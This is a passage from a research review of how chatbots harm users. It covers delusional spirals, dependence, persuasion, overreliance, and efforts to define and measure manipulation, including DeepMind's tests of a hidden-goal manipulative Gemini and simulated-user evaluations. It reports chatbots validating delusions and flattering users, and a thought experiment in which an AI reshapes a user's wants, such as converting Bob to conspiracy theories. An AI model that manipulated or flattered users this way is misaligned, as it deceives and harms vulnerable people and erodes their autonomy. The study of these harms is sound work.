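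The study has no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations and stayed well. GPT-4o may have flattered those people just as much, in which case flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people became deluded. The researchers also excluded chat histories that showed no sign of delusion, so their data can't be used to estimate how often troubled users become deluded. Gemini's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time, but agreement was far lower for some items, particularly whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

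Current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals, according to *DelusionEval* (2026), which had them continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported such spirals. The user is already in trouble when the model takes over, so the test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start and can't show how often one leads a healthy user into a spiral.

A larger collection of cases gives a better idea of the consequences. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from users and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged what each report described:

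| What the report described | Number of reports (of 185) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 | 56.8% |
| Delusions | 102 | 55.1% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 61 | 33.0% |
| Job loss | 31 | 16.8% |
| Thoughts of suicide | 11 | 5.9% |
| Death by suicide | 4 | 2.2% |

In 50 of the 102 reports of delusions, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which Morrin and colleagues think might reflect the chatbots' flattery. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 5.9% an earlier psychosis. These figures don't show that most of these people had been healthy, because the reports were short and nobody checked medical records. Relatives, who may not have known of a diagnosis, mentioned one in 8.9% of their reports, compared with 54.7% of the reports by users themselves.

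In the reports that gave a date, the trouble had mostly begun between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its flattering update that April and let ChatGPT remember past conversations at around the same time, so the timing suggests that the product contributed. But chatbot use was also growing, and press coverage that summer may have prompted more people to report problems. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning and say the findings do not show how common such harm is or that chatbots caused it.

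The raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion. These 185 reports may also overlap with the 19 chat histories from Moore and colleagues, who recruited through the same support group, so the two collections should not count as independent confirmations.

Psychiatric records avoid some of this self-selection. Moore and colleagues cite a large review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Clinicians had little reason to ask about chatbots until recently, so they have probably missed cases. Taken together, this work shows that severe harm happens and that chatbots in such cases often say things no responsible person would. It doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

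### Loneliness and dependence

Far more people use chatbots for company or support than report delusions. In national surveys cited by Moore and colleagues, 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% for mental health. If this use made people even slightly lonelier, the total harm could exceed that of the rare severe cases.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, such as what they felt grateful for, impersonal subjects, such as how history shaped technology, or subjects of their choice. They measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), emotional dependence (from 1 to 5),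 compulsive use and time spent with other people.

Only some of the results come from random assignment:

| Comparison | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent | Voice users were less lonely (by 0.03 to 0.04) and less dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11) |
| Personal subjects or free choice | Random assignment, adjusted for time spent | Personal subjects left people lonelier (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06) |
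| More or less time per day | Correlation | Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people |
| More or less trust in the chatbot | Correlation | People with more trust were more dependent |
| Everyone, before and after | No comparison group | People were slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of others |

The randomised effects are tiny. A difference of 0.04 on a four-point scale is too small for a person to notice, although it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted. People talked for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. But the kind of chatbot affected how long people talked, so the adjusted comparison does not depend only on random assignment and may be distorted.

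The results for heavy use are more worrying and harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which makes it less likely that heavy users were simply lonelier to begin with. But something during the month, such as a breakup, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to heavy or light use, which this trial did not do. The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain why the average person became a little less lonely.

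Some findings contradict common assumptions about which chatbots are risky. Text drew more emotional exchanges and more self-disclosure than either voice did, although a voice seems more human. Among heavy users, those who talked about impersonal subjects were more dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own subjects. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions as well as for comfort. A developer who watched only for romantic or emotional conversations would overlook these users.

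The trial also provides little evidence about the most intense use. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Allan Brooks, by contrast, spent more than 300 hours talking to his chatbot. After the first week, the trial participants' average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 out of 5, close to the bottom of the scale.

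Longer studies have so far found neither clear benefit nor large harm. Sharma and colleagues report that two other randomised trials of sustained use, one led by Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau, found no discernible long-term benefits for psychological health or wellbeing. That counts against companies that advertise their chatbots as a cure for loneliness, but it doesn't show that the chatbots harm users. Chatbots built for treatment may do better. Moore and colleagues describe a trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI chatbot than people on a waiting list did. The technology can apparently help or harm people with mental illness, depending on its design and on who uses it.

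Sceptics also question whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right words. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that existing studies do not establish that people form true attachments to chatbots, or that heavy use is a distinct addiction. This is a fair challenge to much of the evidence. People who use a chatbot every day and would miss it may only have a habit, and researchers can't rule that out by asking how much they would miss it. Transcripts are also ambiguous, since someone who calls Claude their husband could be playing a role. Sharma and colleagues found that more than half of the users in one group of severe cases said explicitly that the relationship was real, but such statements are still weaker evidence than a change in how someone lives.

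A person can be worse off without meeting the criteria for an addiction, for example if they stop seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company. The review's conclusion matters more for estimates of how common dependence is, because researchers haven't agreed on what separates it from frequent use. Until they do, surveys can report very different rates depending on the cutoff they use.

### Persuasion, flattery and wrong advice

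Experiments on belief give stronger evidence of cause than studies of wellbeing, because researchers can measure an opinion immediately before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a model that was 51% more persuasive would move it by about 9.

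Larger models and messages tailored to the individual, both widely feared, mattered less. The more persuasive models worked mainly by supplying a lot of information, and their claims became less accurate as they became more persuasive. This result is hard to classify, because changing someone's mind with facts is rational persuasion, but a listener who cannot check dozens of claims in a few minutes cannot reason about them.

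The experiments measure how much a chatbot can persuade people who have agreed to discuss politics with it, but not how many people would sit through such a conversation at home or how often anyone sets up a chatbot to persuade. Outside an experiment, such a chatbot would have to hold people's attention, as a political advert does. A chatbot that someone already consults every day doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to study persuasion and dependence together.

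The quarrel experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows that a chatbot can change people's judgement even when nobody has trained it to persuade them of anything in particular. Such effects are more worrying if they are common, and mild distortion, which includes ordinary sycophancy, was about 20 times as common in Claude's conversations as severe reality distortion. If a mild case did a twentieth as much harm as a severe one, the mild cases would do about as much harm in total. Nobody has measured how the harm from a mild case compares with that from a severe one, and for most people the harm from a little flattery may fade within a day.

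Overreliance is easiest to demonstrate when the right answer is known. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnoses scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had completed a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but the course did not fully protect them from the errors.

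The sample was small, and doctors might have been more careful with a patient in the room than with cases on paper. The experiment also fixed how often the advice was wrong. In practice, the harm depends on how often a chatbot makes a mistake and how often the person fails to notice. As chatbots become more accurate, people have less reason to check them, so the remaining errors may be more likely to go unnoticed. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says current systems are right so often that people "lose their sense of suspicion over time".

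Outside medicine, people also seem willing to act on what a chatbot tells them. In the trial led by Luettgau, participants readily took an AI's advice on personal matters, though doing so did not improve their wellbeing. But people have to follow advice to benefit from it, and following it is overreliance only when the advice is wrong.

### How experts rank these harms

The fullest comparison with other risks is a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 specialists estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do in the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

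Experts' scores put "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence, 20th for severity. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks were at the top with almost identical scores. But overreliance rose to eighth when the same experts named the three risks that worried them most. Both sides of the debate over whether to widen alignment research can therefore cite these experts, depending on which ranking they use.

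Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, whereas everyone could choose from the full list when naming their worries. The organisers suggest that some experts may also have cared about things the severity scale did not capture. The scale supports this explanation. It lists ten kinds of damage, including deaths and injuries, financial loss, pollution, and harm to privacy or democracy, but has no category for mental health, relationships or the ability to think for oneself. An expert could record a suicide as a physical harm, but would have had trouble recording that millions of people had each become slightly lonelier. One expert who chose overreliance as a top concern was worried about this kind of loss, which "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing".

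The survey also splits harms to users across several categories, so the low rank of overreliance doesn't show how these harms rank as a whole. A chatbot that convinces its user of something false could fall under "false or misleading information", which the survey defines partly by its effect on users' beliefs and autonomy. That risk ranked fifth for severity. The survey groups deliberate manipulation of individuals with fraud and scams, and has separate categories for mass influence and the loss of human agency.

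The estimates may be too high. Even assuming that governments and companies took sensible precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They were specialists who had agreed to take a survey about risk, and earlier research suggests that such people assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. This tendency could inflate the estimates for every risk without greatly changing their order.

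The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a more restrained assessment of the evidence. It says that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people. It also reports early evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking. It finds that AI can change people's beliefs about as effectively as human writers can in experiments, but that documented real-world use of AI to manipulate people is not widespread.

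Neither assessment settles how much research these harms should get. The Delphi survey did not cover how easy each risk is to reduce, and researchers may make better use of their time by working on a moderate harm that developers can cut in half with a year's work than on a graver one that nobody knows how to address.

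## Can manipulation and overtrust be defined and measured?

Developers must be able to measure a harm to show that they have reduced it. Critics of widening alignment research doubt that anyone can measure manipulation or overtrust without imposing their own idea of a good life. It is hard to judge whether a chatbot has changed someone for the worse without such an idea, whereas testing whether a model can write malware doesn't require one. The critics' doubt is more justified for some harms than for others.

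### Where persuasion ends

Unlike rational persuasion, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias. It also differs from coercion because it leaves the person's options open.

Many cases are hard to classify. Making people feel guilty is often manipulative, but perhaps not when they are about to do something seriously immoral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. Manipulation also doesn't always bypass reason. Suppose a politician fills his speeches with biblical phrases so that religious voters will take him for one of their own. The trick works only because the voters draw a conclusion from what they hear. The philosopher Michael Klenk writes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that counterexamples have badly weakened definitions based on bypassing reason. He also rejects the most influential alternative, which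 defines manipulation as trickery, where the manipulator tries to make another person believe, want or feel something the manipulator thinks that person should not.

Trickery also requires intent, which a language model may not have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by calling a system manipulative if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Under the "indifference view", which Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies to recommender systems, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the method was chosen. If designers pick whatever keeps people watching, without caring whether it gives them good reasons to watch, the influence is manipulative even if nobody meant to trick anyone.

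Some alignment researchers doubt that manipulation has a sharp boundary. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, so it is very hard to find a principled difference between counsel and brainwashing. *How much can value learning be disentangled* also denies that there is a boundary between manipulation and explanation, but suggests that developers can still rule out the extreme cases. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similar approach, listing features such as a hidden aim, the exploitation of weaknesses and the targeting of individuals, without requiring all of them to be present. A test built this way can catch a chatbot that invents a deadline to make someone buy something, though people will still disagree about milder cases.

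Researchers at Google DeepMind, building on work by El-Sayed and Brown (2024), made the problem more manageable by separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Harm in the process occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Harm in the outcome occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is against their interests. A chatbot that gets a smoker to buy nicotine patches by lying about when an offer ends causes harm in the process but perhaps not in the outcome.

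This distinction resolves part of the critics' doubt. A tester can establish that the deadline was false without deciding whether the smoker ought to quit. The test still relies on the assumption that people should be able to reason for themselves, but people with very different ideas of a good life can agree on that. A harmful outcome is harder to establish, because somebody has to decide what the smoker's interests are.

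### What Google DeepMind measured

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro for both kinds of harm. Its nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google DeepMind uses such studies to check its models against a manipulation threshold in its safety framework.

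Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering.* The model had a hidden goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive the person or invent misinformation.
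- *Control.* The person talked to no AI and read a set of cards that favoured one side.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (US$3 for Americans) to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

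They reported the effects as odds ratios, which compare each AI condition with the cards. In finance, 327 of the 502 people who began on the opposite side from the explicitly steered model switched to its side, and 175 did not. Among those who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore:

(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) = 3.44

A ratio of 1 means the model and the cards did equally well. In the table below, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

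| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the model or cards favoured | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Moved at least halfway to the end of the scale on the side they already favoured | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

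The model changed opinions more than behaviour, and it seems to have had a much larger effect in finance than in health. But part of that difference comes from the cards. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards its side, the explicitly steered model strengthened the views of 56% in policy, 49% in finance and 59% in health. The cards did so for 47%, 17% and 58%. The model's effect relative to the cards was high in finance because the cards persuaded few people there. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

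To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on other groups. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Explicit steering outperformed non-explicit steering on one outcome in finance and on both measures of opinion in health, but the researchers did not count tactics in those two areas. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore not a reliable guide to how much it changes people's minds.

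The individual tactics also had mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

As Akbulut and colleagues point out, efficacy here also includes the effect of honest arguments. They did not test a chatbot that openly argued for one side, and such a chatbot might also have outperformed the cards. The comparison between the two AI conditions is better evidence about manipulation, and those differences were mostly small. The outcomes also do not show that anyone was worse off, since ethical rules prevented the researchers from doing participants real harm, and moving money into a riskier fund is not necessarily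 a mistake. Counting how many people moved towards the model's goal let the researchers avoid judging what was good for participants, but it measured influence rather than harm.

Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become more certain of their views but more likely to act on them, so a developer that tested only Americans could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

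Tactics are also hard to measure. The language model was right about 94.8% of clear examples but agreed with people on only 57.3% of a harder set with many borderline replies. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder set, they agreed only weakly with the language model and no better than chance with laypeople. This disagreement supports part of the critics' doubt, because a standard that people apply so differently is hard to enforce. But the accuracy on clear examples suggests that developers can already test for blatant manipulation.

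### Effects that build up over many exchanges

Many safety tests examine just one reply to one prompt. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests cannot detect harms that develop gradually. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a safety test, yet the student slowly comes to depend on the companion and to make decisions differently.

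Replies that are acceptable individually can do harm together in several ways. Small biases can add up, as when a manager repeatedly takes slightly slanted advice about whom to hire. Warmth that is harmless once may create an attachment when it comes every evening. Some behaviour, such as a model's claims to have human desires, appears only later in a conversation. In the mathematical model of Chandra and colleagues, a truthful sycophant can do harm over a series of replies even though every fact it reports is true.

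Standard tests also treat all users alike, although models adapt to the person they are talking to. The tests measure what a model writes rather than how it affects people. A tester can classify instructions for a crime as harmful from the text alone, but has to observe users to find out whether flattery makes them dependent.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies hold most chat logs, which also raise privacy concerns, and that controlled studies with people are expensive and somewhat artificial. Simulated users, played by language models, are cheap and let researchers examine situations they could not ethically create, such as a child's growing attachment to a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining these methods. Once an experiment with people shows that a pattern of replies causes harm, developers can check for it with a cheap automated test.

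Following people for months has drawbacks too. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), which argues for training models on long-term outcomes, acknowledges that follow-up data can be sparse and biased, and that collecting it could turn into surveillance. It proposes collecting as little data as possible, and only from users who opt in. That would protect privacy, but the users who opt in may differ from those most at risk.

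### What simulated users can replace

Tests for manipulation already rely heavily on simulated users. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user asking for help with a major life decision. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and also judged the conversation, scoring the model for 15 manipulative tactics and the user for resistance. Higher manipulation scores went with much lower resistance scores (a correlation of about −0.89), and emotional blackmail had the strongest association of any tactic.

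Google DeepMind's studies of real people found no such clear relationship, and people moved less towards the model's side when it appealed to guilt. Simulated users may give in to pressure that real people resent. A judge who has just rated a conversation as manipulative may also be more inclined to rate the user as defeated. Yue and colleagues give useful evidence about which models attempt manipulation, but much weaker evidence about its effect on people.

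Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to both real and simulated participants. With simulated participants, they found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than double the rates with real people. The researchers think this is because the simulated participants conversed differently, but the researchers were also free to give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies.

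Newer simulators still react differently from people. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had language models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a version of GPT-6, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

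That simulator seemed to react to whether the chatbot was right. It objected 58% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a belief that the simulator was supposed to hold but another language model judged to be false. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator refuted it. A test for sycophancy needs a user who holds on to a mistaken belief, but this simulator often corrects the mistake itself.

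Two Claude models came closer to reproducing the difference between real users' reactions to challenges and to endorsements, but they pushed back after 43% to 50% of challenges, about twice as often as real users. Huang relied on language models to label the reactions, so the exact figures are uncertain. In another setting, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people using an AI agent to complete tasks, and found that the simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback. Since the errors run in both directions, developers cannot correct for them with a fixed adjustment. They can use simulated users to find suspicious behaviour quickly, but they need real people to learn whether it does any harm.

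### When a warning causes more mistakes

Overreliance and overtrust are easier to measure, at least where researchers know the right answers. If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user expects it to get 95 right, the user overtrusts it by 15 points. Overreliance needs a separate measure, partly because people may accept wrong answers to avoid responsibility for a decision, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

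A low rate of overreliance isn't always good, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that users of this chatbot follow 76 of its 80 right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones. The developer then adds a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, and users become more cautious:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 15 | 8 |
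| Overreliance | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 20 |
| Total errors | 15 + 4 = 19 | 8 + 20 = 28 |

The warning cuts overreliance almost by half but causes nine more errors overall, assuming that rejecting a right answer always leads to an error and rejecting a wrong one never does. If users who reject a right answer sometimes find it by themselves, the warning causes fewer errors. It breaks even when they do so about 56% of the time, because the 16 extra rejections of right answers then cause only seven errors, as many as the warning prevents.

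The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more damage than one who rejects a right diagnosis and orders another test. In the example, the warning is worthwhile if following a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times (16 ÷ 7) as bad as rejecting a right one. Even this measure therefore depends on a value judgement about how much worse one error is than the other, but hospitals and regulators already make that judgement and can state it openly.

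*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 people received AI advice while answering logic questions and estimating quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but people generally did not get better at telling when to rely on the AI, and some grew more confident after making bad decisions about whether to rely on it.

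*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Showing sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. A developer can tell these two designs apart by measuring how often users accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

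This method works for diagnoses and court citations but not for advice on whether to leave a partner, because no researcher knows the right answer and the advice may change what the person wants.

### Which wants should an AI serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could honour her earlier wish or her present one. The choice gets harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. Suppose its training rewarded her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she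 first asked for help.

Standard theory hides this problem by giving a person one fixed set of wants. It writes R(s, a) for how much the person values the AI's taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the AI tries to make the total as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value becomes R(s, a, θ), and each action can change both the next situation and the next state of mind. The AI's designer then has to decide which θ to use. Over three steps, the main options are:

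- *Earlier wants:* R(s₀, a₀, θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, θ₀) + R(s₂, a₂, θ₀)
- *Wants at each moment:* R(s₀, a₀, θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, θ₂)
- *Later wants:* R(s₀, a₀, θ₃) + R(s₁, a₁, θ₃) + R(s₂, a₂, θ₃)

Another of their characters, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him one at first scores minus 100 points, but once he believes, each further one scores plus 100. An AI that serves his wants at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An AI that serves his later wants has even more freedom to convert him, because it ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human feedback resembles this second approach, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

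Serving Bob's earlier wants would protect him only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the AI will keep him one and undo any change of mind. Serving earlier wants can also make people miserable. Derek longs to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served this first ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. These are the other five:

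| What the AI should serve | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The wants the person would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on them, and can still push someone like Derek into an unhappy life |
| Wants at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | It may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Present wants only, without planning ahead | It misses long-term costs, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes |
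| One set of wants that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of wants the person could come to have | It may rule out every action |

The last option, their own proposal, lets an AI influence a person only if the person would judge the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. Teaching a willing student might pass this test. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the sceptic and the believer want opposite things.

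No formula can settle such cases. Carroll and colleagues show this by using the same numbers to tell a different story, in which the AI introduces Bob to something worthwhile that he dislikes at first. Many people would approve of that. The mathematics therefore supports the critics' view that a developer cannot decide which changes are welcome without making a value judgement.

The difficulty of defining manipulation doesn't justify leaving it out of alignment research. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment requires an AI to try to do what its operator wants. If the AI can change what the operator wants, it needs a way to determine which wants count. The same difficulty underlies Kirk and colleagues' argument for socioaffective alignment. A developer that ignores this problem still makes a choice, because whatever the developer rewards will favour some of a person's wants over others.

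The theory also leaves out information that could help. It includes no way for people to say directly how they would like their wants to change, though Dai thought most people have views about that. It also leaves out how a change came about. It matters whether Alice wants fast food because her doctor has given her good news or because her assistant played down the risks for weeks. A developer could forbid the assistant from playing down the risks without deciding what Alice should eat. Such a rule would still depend on the blurred boundary between persuasion and manipulation, but it would narrow the dispute to how the AI behaved. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants count.

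### Who decides what is good for a user

Training models to protect users' wellbeing can also be criticized as paternalistic, even if a company calls the result coaching. In response, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* proposes letting users choose how much the model challenges them, see a short reason whenever it pushes back, and override it. The paper concedes that this would not remove all paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues add that if a system designed to help people flourish fails some group of them, it is unclear to whom anyone would be accountable.

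The objection is strong against an AI that steers people towards a particular way of life, but much weaker against a rule that forbids invented deadlines or false reassurance, which leaves people free to live as they like. Flattery is an intermediate case, because some adults want it. A default against flattery that users can switch off seems a fair compromise for most of them, but it would fail the people at greatest risk, since someone with a delusion is likely to switch off a setting that makes the model question it. Protecting those people sometimes means overruling them, and critics are right that this needs a justification.

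Ball and Hackemann (2026) raise a related worry about powerful people using the same methods. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, they argue that filtering training data, training on preferences and adding hidden instructions can serve censorship as easily as safety. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, and Grok's tone soon shifted.

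A government could label its opponents' arguments as manipulation and require models to suppress them, and vague definitions would make this easier. Ball and Hackemann try to limit their own charge of misuse to clear cases, where alignment violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see what is happening.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss a view more libertarian than their own. It holds that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous ideas, so perhaps AI companies should not supervise what adults read either. On this view, ways around a model's safeguards are a kind of insurance for freedom, and alignment research should stop trying to eliminate them. Ball and Hackemann want that research to continue, because faulty safeguards have already contributed to suicides and the stakes will rise as AI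 acts more independently. The comparison with Word also fits flattery and manipulation badly, since a word processor does not persuade its users of anything.

Sceptics can say the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban foreign models, and courts in democracies protect free speech. Ball and Hackemann reply that this protection depends on the rule of law and on the ability to enforce it against foreign models. They want companies to open their alignment methods at least to independent auditors, researchers to build better tests for political bias and suppressed information, and users to have a choice of competing models.

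Their warning applies at least as much to narrow alignment as to the wider kind. A censor needs a model that reliably does what its operator wants, and such a model is aligned by Christiano's definition. Research on manipulation could help expose such a censor if the tests treat both sides of a political question alike. Google DeepMind had its model argue both for and against each policy, and an auditor could use a similar design to check that a detector flags the same tactic equally often whichever side uses it.

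## Why these harms have received less research

Alignment researchers have written little about harms to users, partly because these harms are hard to define. Other proposed explanations include commercial incentives, access to data, the cost of studying people, how AI companies divide up their work, and the field's history. The size of the gap depends on which research one counts.

### Counting the papers

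For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. To find the safety and reliability research, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment", which removed about half of the papers. They then used a language model to screen the rest, which left 1,178.

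To find research on AI in real use, they ran a separate keyword search. Papers on eight subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. These are shares of all generative AI papers, and they include some that have little to do with safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Strauss's own summary, uses the 4% to claim that 96% of the companies' *safety* research covers only the period before release, which the data do not show.

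One of the eight subjects comes close to harms to users. It covers papers that mention sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features or reward hacking. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 6 such papers from companies and 16 from universities, about 0.4% of each group's papers on generative AI. None dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots. The true share of papers on harms to users could be lower, because reward hacking often has nothing to do with users, or higher, because the search did not include words such as "overreliance" or "companion".

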